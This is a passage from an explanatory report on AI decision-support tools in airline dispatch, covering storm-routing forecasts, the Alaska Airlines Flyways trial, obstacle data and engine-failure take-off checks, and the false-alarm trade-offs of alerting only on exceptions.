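The calculation also needs a well-calibrated forecast, one in which events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, checked calibration for record-breaking heat in 2022. Three days ahead, records occurred 1.48 times as often as the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble predicted. If a storm forecast had the same bias, a stated 15% chance of closure would mean a true chance of about 22%, and the better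 choice would change from the gap to the detour.

Both delays also depend on when the crew chooses the route. If they can still turn towards the detour an hour into the flight, with a newer forecast, a closure may add much less than 40 minutes. A useful tool would therefore give the chance of closure and the last point at which switching to the detour adds little time.

### Why an average delay is not a safety criterion

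At a 10% chance of closure, flying through the gap causes half the average delay of the detour. But one flight in ten would need fuel for 40 more minutes. The legal minimum for a US domestic flight includes a 45-minute reserve, and unless the dispatcher had added fuel for the longer route, a closure could use up nearly all of that reserve. Extra fuel would solve that problem, but its weight makes the aircraft burn more.

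The 40-minute figure also holds only if the crew turns back in time. If the storms close around the aircraft, they could cause hail damage or injuries. An average would let small savings on thousands of flights offset one such encounter, and no airline or regulator would accept that trade.

The tool therefore has to apply safety as a limit before it compares delays. A route should qualify only if the flight can end safely in every outcome the operator considers plausible, including one where a gap between storms closes. If a tool instead penalizes routes near storms in its scoring, a large enough fuel saving can outweigh the penalty. Buyers should ask which method a product uses.

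Someone also has to decide how unlikely an outcome must be before the tool may ignore it. An ensemble of forecasts isn't enough to settle this, because even if none of 50 independent, unbiased forecasts shows a gap in the weather closing, the chance that it closes could be as high as about 6%.

Averaging over a whole network creates a further problem, because the flight that takes the risk may not be one that benefits. Choi, Idris and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and Optimal Utilization of Pathfinding Flights during Convective Weather*, describe how US controllers reopen departure routes after storms. They ask one aircraft, the pathfinder, to try the route, and release the flights waiting behind it if it gets through. This saves time for the waiting flights but exposes the pathfinder to extra risk and a rougher ride. On 31 July 2024, Delta flight 569 tried to reopen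 a departure route from the New York area and had to switch to another route in the air because of the weather.

Storm observations and short-term forecasts are too uncertain to show whether a particular route is usable, so controllers use a flight, called a pathfinder, to test it. A flight can decline this role, and that choice matters more if software selects the candidates. A tool that minimises total delay could recommend a route that makes a flight the pathfinder without indicating this to the dispatcher.

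### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Flyways, made by Air Space Intelligence, is the best-documented AI routing tool at an airline. It can predict weather and traffic eight hours or more ahead, including the probable positions of other aircraft, and it alerts the dispatcher when it finds a better route. In *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*, Kahn (2021) reports that Flyways can revise a route several times in the two hours before take-off, when dispatchers used to leave the plan alone.

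Alaska Airlines tried Flyways for six months from mid-2020. According to Alaska Airlines (2021), Flyways found a possible saving on 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. If each of those flights received one recommendation, about a fifth of all mainline flights used a Flyways route. The airline reported a total saving of 480,000 gallons of fuel, and Kahn gives an average saving of 5.3 minutes per flight in the trial.

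Later figures are similar in size. Kwon reports an average saving of 2.7 minutes per flight from January to September 2022. Alaska Airlines reported saving more than 1.2 million gallons of fuel in 2023, with savings of 3–5% on flights longer than four hours. The total is worthwhile but small, at roughly 0.16% of the about 750 million gallons the airline burned each year before the pandemic.

In 2026, an NPR story carried by WLRN put the savings at roughly a million gallons of fuel a year and "tens of thousands of hours" in the air. These figures are inconsistent, because even 10,000 hours a year would mean only 100 gallons for each hour saved, far less than a jet airliner burns.

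All these figures come from the airline, which does not explain what it compared the Flyways routes with. A canned route would be a weak baseline, because a good dispatcher might have improved on it without Flyways. The airline's reports also omit how often flights on the suggested routes met turbulence or had to divert around storms, so they provide evidence about efficiency but little about safety.

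The 32% acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell whether dispatchers use their own judgement, though it has attracted attention as a sign that they do. Suppose the tool makes 100 suggestions, 20 of them bad. Two dispatchers could each accept 32, one by accepting only good suggestions and the other by accepting 12 good ones and all 20 bad ones.

A low rate does not prove that the advice was poor, either. Pasha Saleh, then the airline's director of flight operations, told Kahn that dispatchers sometimes refused a route through a storm that Flyways predicted would clear before the aircraft arrived. Such a refusal may be overcautious or sensible, depending on the forecast. Saleh said dispatchers also refused efficient routes for a reason unrelated to the weather, because they thought the FAA would reject them.

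Alaska expected dispatchers to accept suggestions more often as they became used to the software. A rise in acceptance could mean that the suggestions had improved or that dispatchers were checking them less. In a 1994 flight-planning experiment, some participants accepted poor routes that software had suggested. Flyways also prompts dispatchers for a reason when they reject a suggestion, and it learns from their answers. It may learn about real constraints this way, but it may also learn to propose whatever dispatchers tend to accept. Kwon notes that some of the data need filtering out so that the software does not merely imitate dispatchers.

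Weather decisions are unusually well suited to further study because radar records conditions on the rejected route as well as the chosen one. An airline could save each forecast and decision, then check later whether the storm had cleared. It would need many cases, because flying through a gap with a 30% chance of closing is a poor choice even on the days when the gap stays open.

Other operators have adopted the software without waiting for such evidence. The NPR story lists Delta, United, the US Army and the US Air Force as later customers. In June 2026 the FAA gave the company an $875 million, 12-year contract to help coordinate schedules and routes before departure, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). If the airlines' tools and the FAA's system come to use the same predictions, a controller's approval will be a weaker check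 on a dispatcher's route.

### How far ahead the forecasts can be trusted

A dispatcher who is told that a storm will dissipate needs to know how often such predictions come true. Some of the best recent evidence comes from tests of StormScope, a model that the chip company NVIDIA built with US government storm researchers and trained directly on satellite, radar and lightning data. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), a leading physics-based model, on 929 forecasts from spring and summer 2025. The table gives results for radar echoes of at least 40 dBZ, which indicate moderate to heavy rain.

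| Time ahead | Echoes caught, StormScope | Echoes caught, WoFS | Predicted echoes that appeared, StormScope | Predicted echoes that appeared, WoFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% | 47% | 75% | 55% |
| 60 minutes | 64% | 40% | 65% | 48% |
| 120 minutes | 50% | 34% | 53% | 45% |

This is a large improvement, and StormScope also predicted new storms better than WoFS did in the first 20 minutes. But the rarest and most dangerous weather remained hard to predict. At two hours, both models predicted about 10% or less of the 55 dBZ echoes, which indicate very heavy rain or hail, and little skill remained at three hours. *Exploring the role of input data on hail nowcast skill* (2026) similarly describes machine-learned storm forecasts as generally losing skill quickly and becoming too smooth, with hail particularly hard to predict.

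The Seattle flight needed a forecast four hours ahead. At that range a tool may reasonably predict storms somewhere over the northern plains, but these results give no reason to believe it can locate a gap between them. Even the shorter forecasts may be less precise than they appear. Pathak and colleagues scored them within squares 33 kilometres wide, so a forecast could count as correct even if it put the storm in the gap instead of beside it.

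Machine-learned forecasts do better with large weather patterns, which change more slowly. The US weather agency NOAA now runs an AI ensemble of 31 forecasts. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that it stays skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than the agency's traditional ensemble and needs 9% of the computing power. A combined set of 62 AI and physics-based forecasts did better than either alone. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) found that steering the European physics model towards its machine-learned counterpart kept upper-air forecasts outside the tropics skilful for up to 12–18 hours longer.

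Ensemble forecasts have also resolved some doubts about how well AI predicts extreme weather. In earlier tests, AI models underestimated record-breaking events, but those tests mostly used single, averaged forecasts, which smooth out extremes. Wessel and colleagues compared whole ensembles and found that 39–45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the European physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A statistical correction reduced the European figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble then predicted records too often. Heat matters to dispatchers because it lowers the weight at which an aircraft can take off.

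Van Velthoven and colleagues found less reassuring results for near-ground wind, which can make a runway unusable. The four AI ensembles they tested had a smaller advantage over the physics-based ensemble for winds far beyond the local record and for forecasts further ahead. The ranking of single forecasts could also reverse when the researchers changed only the dataset they treated as the truth. An airline comparing products should therefore score them against measurements from the airports it uses.

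A model that predicts clear-air turbulence can score well in testing and still be weak at predicting rare events. In *Predictive Modeling of High-Altitude Clear Air Turbulence in the United States*, Gökdeniz and Ülkü (2026) trained a model on pilot reports, weather data and aircraft characteristics. It reached an AUC of 0.904, meaning it gave a randomly chosen turbulent case a higher risk than a randomly chosen smooth one about 90% of the time. But they had balanced the data so that exactly half of the 38,426 cases were turbulent, and turbulence is much rarer on real flights.

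Suppose a model catches 87% of turbulent cases and gives a false alarm on 17% of smooth ones. If half the cases are turbulent, about 84% of its warnings are right. But suppose only 1 in 100 stretches of a route is turbulent. Among 10,000 stretches, the model gives 87 correct warnings and 1,683 false ones, so only about 5% of its warnings are right. A routing tool that acted on every warning would send flights on long detours around smooth air.

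## Checking obstacles and take-off performance

A take-off calculation depends mostly on facts that someone could measure, such as the runway's length and the height of a crane beyond it, whereas a route around storms depends on a forecast. Regulations set the safety margins, and the arithmetic is simple enough for software to get right every time. Most of the danger is that people or other programs will give the software wrong numbers.

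### Where obstacle data come from and how they go out of date

In the United States, obstacle data begin with the builder. CFR's *Safe, Efficient Use, and Preservation of the Navigable Airspace* requires builders to notify the FAA at least 45 days before they start construction or apply for a permit, whichever comes first. According to San Diego County's *Construction Crane Notice*, this covers cranes within 20,000 feet of a runway that extend above a line rising 1 foot for every 100 feet of distance from it, and cranes farther out that extend more than 200 feet above the ground. The county's page gives the notice period as 30 days, so a builder who relied on it could file late.

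The FAA studies each proposal but cannot forbid the structure. If it finds a hazard and the developer builds anyway, the agency changes the flight procedures around the structure. In *Proposal To Consider the Impact of One Engine Inoperative Procedures* (Federal Register, 2014), the FAA acknowledged that its studies had considered only flight with all engines working, and proposed to include engine failures at airports that define a departure area for them. Under the older practice, a finding of "no hazard" did not show that a jet with a failed engine could clear the structure, so the flight operator had to work that out.

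The FAA publishes a database of structures it has verified. The database covers everything more than 200 feet above the ground, plus lower structures that affect the airspace around airports with approach procedures, according to the FAA's *Digital Obstacle File (DOF)* page. According to the FAA's *Obstacles Team AJV-A32*, analysts look for proof that a structure is complete and give each entry a code for its accuracy. The agency issues the main file every 56 days and another version daily, so a tool that loads only the main file can be almost eight weeks behind.

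Even the daily file depends on people reporting what they build. The FAA warns that the file omits many structures still under construction and that reports of finished ones may arrive late. In its *Data Product Notice* (2025), the FAA told users to expect about 9,000 obstacle studies to enter the database over one weekend that September. A departure could therefore have passed its obstacle check on Friday and failed it on Monday even if nothing had been built in between.

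Cranes are especially difficult because they may stand for only a few weeks, and a NOTAM may be the only record of them that reaches the flight operator. The FAA's *Airport Obstacle Analysis* (2020), guidance for airlines and charter companies, tells them to count cranes, ships and trains as obstacles unless they can establish that the object will be absent at take-off. It warns that any single data source may be incomplete. It also advises operators to reassess a departure when an important NOTAM appears between regular reviews, but sets no deadline. Buyers should therefore ask a vendor how a crane reported in a morning NOTAM gets into that afternoon's take-off calculation, and who enters it.

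### The check for an engine failure

Airlines plan every take-off for a possible engine failure. The crew calculates a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, the crew can stop on the runway. After V1, they continue the take-off on the remaining power.

eCFR's *Airplanes* limits the weight so that both choices are possible. The distance to accelerate and then stop must fit within the runway plus any stopway, a strip beyond the end that can support an aircraft during an abandoned take-off. The distance to take off and reach 35 feet may also include a clearway, an obstacle-free area beyond the runway, but only up to half the runway's length. The run along the ground must fit on the runway itself. Besides the temperature and the wind, the calculation has to account for the airport's elevation and the runway's slope.

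The aircraft must then clear any obstacles beyond the runway. eCFR's *Climb* requires a twin-engine jet with one engine failed and its wheels up to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 2.4%, or 2.4 feet for every 100 feet forward. eCFR's *Takeoff flight path* subtracts 0.8 percentage points as a margin, which leaves a "net" gradient of 1.6%. The net path must pass at least 35 feet above each obstacle, or at least 200 feet to one side of it inside the airport boundary and 300 feet outside.

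Wind and imprecise flying can push an aircraft off its track, so operators usually check a wider area. In one method that the FAA accepts, a straight departure has to clear everything within this distance on each side of the track:

*half-width = 0.0625 × distance from the end of the runway*

At 10,000 feet from the runway, that is 625 feet on each side. The half-width grows to a maximum of 2,000 feet. On a departure with a turn, it grows twice as fast from the start of the turn, up to 3,000 feet.

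Published departure procedures typically assume a climb of 200 feet per nautical mile, about 3.3%, with all engines running. A twin-engine jet may manage that easily on two engines but fall well short on one, so a tool that checks only the published procedure has not checked whether the aircraft would clear obstacles after an engine failure.

### A new crane beyond the runway

Suppose a twin-engine jet takes off straight ahead over flat ground, reaches 35 feet at the end of the runway, and then climbs at a net 1.6%. A builder has put up a 180-foot crane directly under the jet's track, 10,000 feet past the end of the runway.

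*height of the net path = 35 + 0.016 × 10,000 = 195 feet*

*tallest permitted obstacle = 195 − 35 = 160 feet*

The crane is 20 feet too tall, so the jet may not take off at that weight on that path.

The operator can reduce the weight. To pass 35 feet above the crane, the net path must reach 215 feet, which requires a net gradient of 1.8% and an actual one of 2.6%. For a shallow climb, the gradient is roughly:

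*gradient = (thrust − drag) ÷ weight*

If drag is a tenth of the weight, thrust has to rise from 12.4% of the weight to 12.6%. With the same engine, the weight must fall by about 1.6%. For a 70-tonne jet, that is 1.1 tonnes, or about 11 passengers with their bags. The true figure would be slightly smaller because a lighter jet also leaves the ground sooner.

The operator can instead change the departure. Many operators use a special route for engine failures that turns away from the obstacles. An engine may fail after the aircraft has passed the turn, so the analysis has to cover that case too. Crews must also know the route. In October 2023 the FAA's *Operator Use of Airport Runway Obstacle Analysis Products* reported that some charter operators lacked the authorisation, knowledge or training to use such analyses properly.

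The crane's position matters as much as its height. If it stood 650 feet to one side of the track, the straight-departure method would exclude it, and a 30-foot error in its recorded position could change that result. The crane might also be missing from the database. At 180 feet, it is below the general 200-foot threshold, so it would qualify for inclusion only as a lower structure near an airport, and the contractor might take it down before the FAA had verified it.

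Helicopters and drones that fly low face this problem along the whole route, because they may never climb above the obstacles. A wire or mast 150 feet high and far from any airport doesn't affect a cruising airliner, and the US database need not include it. The FAA also says it can enter only single points, not lines or areas, so the file can show the towers of a power line but not the wires between them. Software for low flights needs other maps, recent surveys or sensors on the aircraft, because an area with no obstacles in the FAA's file may still contain some.

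### How a misread notice puts a wrong number into a correct calculation

Suppose the crane appears only in a NOTAM, which gives its height as 55 metres above the runway. A language model extracts the number without the unit and passes it to the take-off software, which expects feet.

| Step | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the notice | 55 metres | 55 metres |
| Height passed to the software | 180 feet | 55 feet |
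| Height the net path must reach | 215 feet | 90 feet |
| Height the net path does reach | 195 feet | 195 feet |
| Result | Fails by 20 feet | Passes with 105 feet to spare |

The take-off software calculates both columns correctly. A check for absurd values would not flag 55 feet, which is a believable height for a crane. The dispatcher sees a pass with a generous margin, the kind of result people are least likely to question.

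This error would probably not cause a collision, because the regulatory margins would cover it. A jet that climbed at its actual 2.4% would be at 275 feet over the crane, 95 feet above the top. But the margins would not cover the same mistake with a crane of 90 metres, or 295 feet. The software would accept it as a 90-foot obstacle, and a jet that lost an engine at the worst moment would reach the crane 20 feet below the top.

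On almost every flight, both engines keep running and the jet climbs far above the crane, so nobody would learn from those flights that the number was wrong. A model can lose other details just as easily, such as which end of the runway the crane is near.

### Does calling exact software solve the problem?

At an industry conference in November 2026, Matt Liotta, chief business officer of the charter company FlyExclusive, argued that AI should not do work that has to be right every time, according to AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026). An AI model produces a likely answer, and even if it is right 99.99% of the time, some tasks in aviation need 100%. His example was an unfinished clearance, "cleared for runway". A person who had not heard the runway number would refuse to guess, but a model would supply one. "If you need determinism, you can't let AI do it," Liotta said, adding that AI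 can call a deterministic tool, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and work with the result.

Liotta is right about the arithmetic. A language model that estimated the jet's height over the crane might produce a plausible but wrong number, while ordinary software can be exact, and engineers can test it against the manufacturer's data. The regulations also support this view. Where conditions differ from those in the flight manual, the eCFR allows a computed result only if it is substantially as accurate as a direct test.

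But the chain above already follows Liotta's advice. The model called a deterministic tool and accepted its answer, which was still wrong because the model had supplied the wrong height. Deterministic software gives the same result for the same input, even when that input is wrong. A language model could also be set to read a notice the same way every time, but if that reading were wrong, it would repeat the error every time.

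Liotta's 99.99% figure also applies to reading notices. At that accuracy, an airline whose software read 50,000 notices a day would still get about five wrong readings daily. Most would be harmless, and the strongest models in late 2026 may confuse metres with feet only very rarely. But the rarity of errors also encourages complacency. Liotta described users who stop double-checking and get "a little bit lazy because it's always right", until someone who receives their work finds a mistake.

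So the rule about exact tasks has to cover the inputs too. When the airport or the FAA publishes an obstacle or runway length as structured data, the number should go straight to the take-off software without a language model rewriting it. When the number exists only in the text of a notice, a model can find the notice, but a person or an independent source should confirm the value before anyone relies on a passing result. A model can also stop a calculation when a notice appears to conflict with the runway data. A false alarm would cause a delay of a few minutes, but the calculation would still go ahead if the model missed a notice.

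### Two take-offs from a shortened runway

In two incidents at Melbourne in September 2023, the pilots chose the wrong input and their software calculated correctly from it. Neither incident involved AI. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes both in *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025).

Each night, resurfacing work cut the take-off run on runway 34 from 3,657 metres to 2,089. On 7 September, the crew of a Malaysia Airlines Airbus A330 calculated their take-off for the full length. They lifted off beyond the temporary end of the runway and crossed the edge of the work area at about 23 feet. A worker said their vehicle "shook violently". Eleven days later, the crew of a Bamboo Airways Boeing 787 did the same and crossed at about 15 feet. Neither aircraft was damaged, but one worker reported a stress-related injury.

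Both crews used tablet apps that had two entries for runway 34, one for the normal runway and one for the runway during the works, and both picked the normal one. When a runway is longer than an aircraft needs, these apps calculate a lower thrust setting to reduce engine wear. The lower thrust lengthens the take-off run. The ATSB compared the results for the two entries.

| | A330, full runway | A330, shortened runway | 787, full runway | 787, shortened runway |
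|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust | Reduced | Full | Reduced | Full |
| Flap setting | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Decision speed (knots) | 159 | 136 | 165 | 144 |
| Distance to accelerate and stop (metres) | 3,463 | 2,047 | 3,500 | 2,205 |

The distance available for stopping that month was 2,239 metres, so both aircraft could have taken off safely with the correct settings. With the settings they used, the larger danger was an abandoned take-off. The work area began 2,539 metres along the runway. If either crew had abandoned the take-off just below the decision speed, their aircraft would have run more than 900 metres into the work area, based on the calculated stopping distances.

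In each crew, the pilots cross-checked by running the calculation separately and comparing the results, which agreed because everyone had selected the full runway. This could catch a typing error by one pilot, but not a mistaken belief that they all shared.

They had several chances to correct that belief. The notice was in both briefing packages, listed fifth of 10 runway notices for one crew and sixth of 19 airport notices for the other. Both crews also listened to a recorded airport broadcast that mentioned the restriction, but they wrote down only the runway in use and the weather. For the Bamboo crew, as at San Francisco, a delay made the notice more relevant. The shortened runway came into use five minutes after their scheduled departure. Repeated power failures on the aircraft then made them late and took up the time when they would normally have reviewed the notices again.

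A warning after the first incident did not prevent the second. The airport sent all its airlines a safety alert about crews selecting the wrong runway length, and Bamboo acknowledged it on 13 September. The airline decided not to update its internal notice because it already contained the runway data. The airport also asked Australia's air traffic service to have controllers mention the shortened runway in take-off clearances, but the service declined because the wording was not standard. US controllers have added the word "shortened" to such clearances since 2011, and some pilots there said they had not known about a restriction until they heard the word. In April 2026, Travel Weekly's *Melbourne Airport near miss avoided catastrophic event ‘only by good luck’* reported that the ATSB had welcomed changes to Australian air traffic control made in response to the incidents.

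The dispatchers at both airlines had used the correct runway length. They calculated that the aircraft could take off without reducing its weight, so they did not point out the notice to the crews, and the Bamboo dispatcher's email indicated that there were no special NOTAMs. The airlines expected dispatchers to highlight a shortened runway but had not made this clear enough to them. Comparing the runway length in the dispatcher's calculation with the one in the crew's would have exposed the error at the gate.

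When a flight passed the take-off performance check, the dispatchers acted as if the crew did not need to hear about it. But both flights passed only if the pilots used full thrust and more flap, and the pilots could not know this without knowing about the runway. Software that flags only flights that fail a limit would not have flagged either one.

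## Deciding which flights need a person's attention

The Melbourne take-offs showed that management by exception works only as well as its rule for what counts as an exception, because that rule determines which flights a dispatcher opens and which leave without further review.

### What makes a flight an exception

The simplest rule is a fixed limit. The software might flag a flight if its fuel is less than 10 minutes above the legal minimum, or if the forecast visibility at the destination is below 3 miles. Users can learn such a rule and predict what it will flag. But it treats a flight that barely passes the same as one that passes easily. A flight with 11 minutes of spare fuel, 3.5 miles of visibility and a barely usable alternate would not be flagged, although the combination would worry most dispatchers.

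People also disagree about where to put the limit. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) let six air traffic controllers divide flights between themselves and an automated system. One suggested division separated "basic" flights from "complex" ones at a height change of 2,000 feet. Some controllers preferred 5,000 feet, but their behaviour matched neither figure. They let the automation handle 70% of level flights for nearly the whole flight, compared with 50% of flights that had to climb or descend at all.

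Software can instead combine many facts into a predicted risk. Zoran Savic told Aviation Week that one such product monitors the weather in the background, raises an alert when conditions deteriorate, and sorts the alerts by severity. A risk score can identify a flight with three thin margins, but users may struggle to see why one flight scored slightly higher than another.

The score also needs to account for how flights affect one another. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft, found that a flight's difficulty for controllers depended mostly on how it might interact with other flights. Dispatchers face a similar problem. Ten flights may each have a suitable alternate, but if all ten name the same small airport, it may not have room for them. A tool that scores flights one at a time would miss this.

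The controllers in the Delft research broadly agreed on which flights were easiest and hardest, but differed more about the flights in between, where a threshold usually has to go. In the first experiment, they also mostly ignored the divisions that the software suggested. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator* (Verkade, 2026) reports a similar result with a program that counted predicted interactions. The program consistently gave the more complex flights to the human, but the two controllers who tried it reassigned many flights and had little trust in it. Two people are weak evidence, but they could correct the program's choices because they saw all the traffic, whereas a dispatcher who filters the screen sees only the flights the software has chosen.

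Another approach is to flag cases where the software is uncertain. If a tool reads each notice five times and takes the majority answer, it could flag a notice on which the readings split three to two. This works for ambiguous notices but not for consistent mistakes. If the model reads a 55-metre crane as 55 feet all five times, the readings agree and the tool doesn't flag the notice.

The clearest exception is a flight for which the software cannot produce a legal plan. Airbus (2022) announced a system for its flight-planning subsidiary NAVBLUE that can find the best compliant route and file it without help. If a disruption then makes the plan unworkable, the dispatcher uses the software to look for another route and submits it only if the delay is acceptable. Nobody can overlook a flight with no plan, because it cannot leave. But software can often find a plan that is legal but poor, and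 a rule that flags only flights without a legal plan would not catch it.

Acceptable flight plans can also fail the checks. According to slides from EUROCONTROL, which manages Europe's air traffic network, its staff can override these errors, which can result from, for example, a temporary instruction or an unusual flight profile.

These rules mostly detect trouble, which does not always require a person's help. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), call a disturbance an "anomaly" and reserve "exception" for a judgement that whoever is handling it is not coping, or soon won't be. A storm across the route is an anomaly. The dispatcher has nothing to do if the software has already found a good detour, but needs to know if the detour is bad. The software can easily measure the storm, but to flag a bad detour it must detect that its own plan is poor.

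### The case for showing people fewer flights

In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Taylor advised giving managers condensed reports that pointed out the exceptions, leaving them free to think about policy. Jeppesen makes much the same argument for dispatchers. An airline has hundreds or thousands of flights a day, and if dispatchers watch them all equally, they spend most of their time on flights that need no action and find the serious problems late.

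Jeppesen's dashboard separates "critical" flights, such as those with a weather diversion or technical fault, from "warning" flights, which may have a minor delay or need a fuel adjustment. In the company's example, the dashboard flags 10 of 150 flights and the other 140 proceed. Jeppesen expects this filtering to bring faster responses, less stress and more time for improving routes and managing disruptions.

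Field research supports part of this case. Munro and Mogford, in *Managing variability*, observed and interviewed 15 dispatchers, chief dispatchers and air traffic coordinators at three US airlines. Each airline tracked its flights in a spreadsheet with one row per flight and about 27 columns. When the expected weight of an aircraft changed, the only sign was a new number in one cell. Dispatchers copied the old number into a notes column so that they could compare the two later, but they had to remember to check. Software can detect every such change immediately, and if it flagged them, dispatchers would not have to rely on memory.

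Some workloads are also too large for people to read everything. EUROCONTROL's *Automating flight plan processing with AI* reports that its software processed 96.32% of flight plans without help in 2014 and 96.79% in 2016. After the agency introduced data science techniques, the rate rose to 98% by the end of 2017 and 99.5% in summer 2019. At 30,000 plans a day, the number left for staff would fall from about 1,100 at the 2014 rate to 150 at the 2019 rate. The pass rate measures saved labour, but it does not show how many of the plans that passed should have been stopped for review.

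As a safeguard, Taylor's scheme required an assistant to go carefully over all the reports before they reached the manager. On a dispatcher's dashboard, the software does the assistant's job.

### What happens to 150 flights

Jeppesen's illustration includes no error rates, so any calculation has to assume them. Suppose that 10 of the 150 flights in a shift have a real problem, and that the tool catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the other 140.

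*real problems flagged = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5*

*false alarms = 0.04 × 140 = 5.6*

*real problems missed = 10 − 9.5 = 0.5*

The dispatcher receives about 15 flags per shift, of which about 9.5 are real, and the tool misses one problem every two shifts. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool sorts 96% of all flights correctly, yet more than a third of the flags the dispatcher sees are false, because there are 14 sound flights for every one with a problem.

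On average, the 135 unflagged flights contain half a problem, or one in every 270 flights. If each check takes three minutes, a dispatcher would spend an average of 13.5 hours checking unflagged flights to find one problem. Leaving them unopened is a reasonable choice for one person on an ordinary day. But an airline with 20 such shifts would miss an average of 10 problems a day. Most would be minor or caught by someone else, but the airline would have no reason to assume that all would be.

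If the tool gives each flight a risk score, the airline can change the score at which the tool flags a flight. The table shows the effect, assuming that the scores of sound flights and problem flights form two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give 95% and 4% at the original setting.

| Setting | Sound flights wrongly flagged | Problems caught | False alarms per shift | All flags per shift | Problems missed |
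|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 86% | 1.4 | 10 | 1.4 per shift |
| Original | 4% | 95% | 5.6 | 15 | 1 every 2 shifts |
| Loose | 10% | 98.3% | 14 | 24 | 1 every 6 shifts |
| Very loose | 20% | 99.5% | 28 | 38 | 1 every 19 shifts |

The strict setting flags 10 flights and leaves 140, as in Jeppesen's illustration. But one or two of the 10 flags are false, and the tool misses one or two real problems among the 140. A short list of flags may mean that the tool is accurate, or only that its threshold is high.

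As the setting is loosened, each extra problem caught brings more false alarms. Moving from the original setting to the loose one adds about 26 false alarms for every extra problem caught, and the next step adds nearly 120. If clearing a false alarm takes four minutes, that last step adds almost eight hours of work per extra problem caught.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the problem. Where both errors cost only time or money, the tool should flag a flight when:

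*chance of a problem > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)*

Suppose a false alarm takes 4 minutes to clear and a missed fuel adjustment creates 36 minutes of work. The tool should then flag any flight with more than a 10% chance of needing an adjustment. If missing a different problem creates 100 times as much work, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. A single threshold for every problem will therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others. For problems that could injure people, the airline should first decide how many misses it can accept and then find the staff to clear the false alarms that result.

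Navies make this choice when they search for mines. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that designers set automated detection systems to flag readily to reduce the risk of missing a target, but that the many false alarms may lower users' trust.

No threshold will catch a problem that is missing from the tool's data. If a new crane isn't in the database or a notice, the departure gets the same low score it got before the crane went up. The bell curves leave out such cases, so a real tool would still miss some problems even at the very loose setting.

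### How users respond to misses and false alarms

The table assumes that the dispatcher handles every flag properly, but people change how they use a tool in response to its errors. Researchers measure this change through compliance and reliance, which *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) explains with a smoke detector. Compliance is leaving the building when the alarm sounds, and reliance is staying when it doesn't. For a dispatcher, compliance means acting on a flag, and reliance means leaving an unflagged flight alone.

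In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested 68 people who monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. One version of the aid was always right. The others were right 70% of the time, including one that tended to miss collisions and one that tended to give false alarms. False alarms are usually more noticeable than misses, which could have explained differences in earlier experiments, so the researchers made both equally noticeable.

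Participants complied less with the aid that gave false alarms and relied less on the one that missed collisions. Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts. According to Yamani, trust grew during the experiment only when the aid made no errors, and trust helped explain the change in compliance but not in reliance.

For an airline, loosening the threshold could therefore partly defeat its own purpose. At the loose setting in the table, the tool flags 9.8 of the 10 real problems. If the extra false alarms lead dispatchers to dismiss one real flag in 20, they handle 9.3, fewer than the 9.5 they would have handled at the original setting by acting on every flag.

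A strict threshold should have the opposite effect, because people check more for themselves when they know a tool misses things. But participants in the drone experiment could see the misses, while a dispatcher may never learn that an unflagged flight had a problem and so may keep relying on a tool that misses many problems.

The size of the drone effects may not carry over to dispatch. Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can be worse than none. The direction of the effects is more likely to hold, because earlier work found the same pattern.

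Distrust can also spread from one function to another. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants watched two drones at once, and they trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable. If a dashboard puts unreliable turbulence alerts and highly reliable runway alerts under the same "warning" label, dispatchers may learn to discount both.

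### What the averages hide

The number of real problems varies from shift to shift, even if it averages 10. Suppose nine calm shifts have 4 problems each and one stormy shift has 64. If the tool is as accurate as before, it raises about 10 flags on a calm shift and about 64 on the stormy one. At eight minutes per flag, the work takes a little over an hour on a calm shift and more than eight and a half hours on the stormy one. The tool misses five problems over the ten shifts, about three of them on the stormy shift.

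That estimate is optimistic, because bad weather also causes more false alarms by pushing many sound flights close to the threshold. Savic describes human expertise as vital during irregular operations, which is also when dispatchers have the least time for each flight. Munro and Mogford found that dispatchers with several releases due together would finish some early. Dispatchers cannot do the same with exceptions, which they can't work on until they arise. An airline that sets the number of flights per desk from the average will therefore have too few dispatchers during irregular operations.

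The dispatcher also doesn't know the history of a flagged flight. At one airline in the field study, dispatchers added 1,000 pounds to each aircraft's estimated weight so that small changes would not force them to recalculate the fuel. Load planners had already added another 1,000 pounds. When a flight was close to its maximum weight, the dispatcher had to remember how much of the allowance remained. Dispatchers also remembered which captains usually asked for extra fuel and planned for it from the start. If software has planned the flight and flags it as overweight 40 minutes before departure, the dispatcher has to reconstruct these details while the fuel truck waits.

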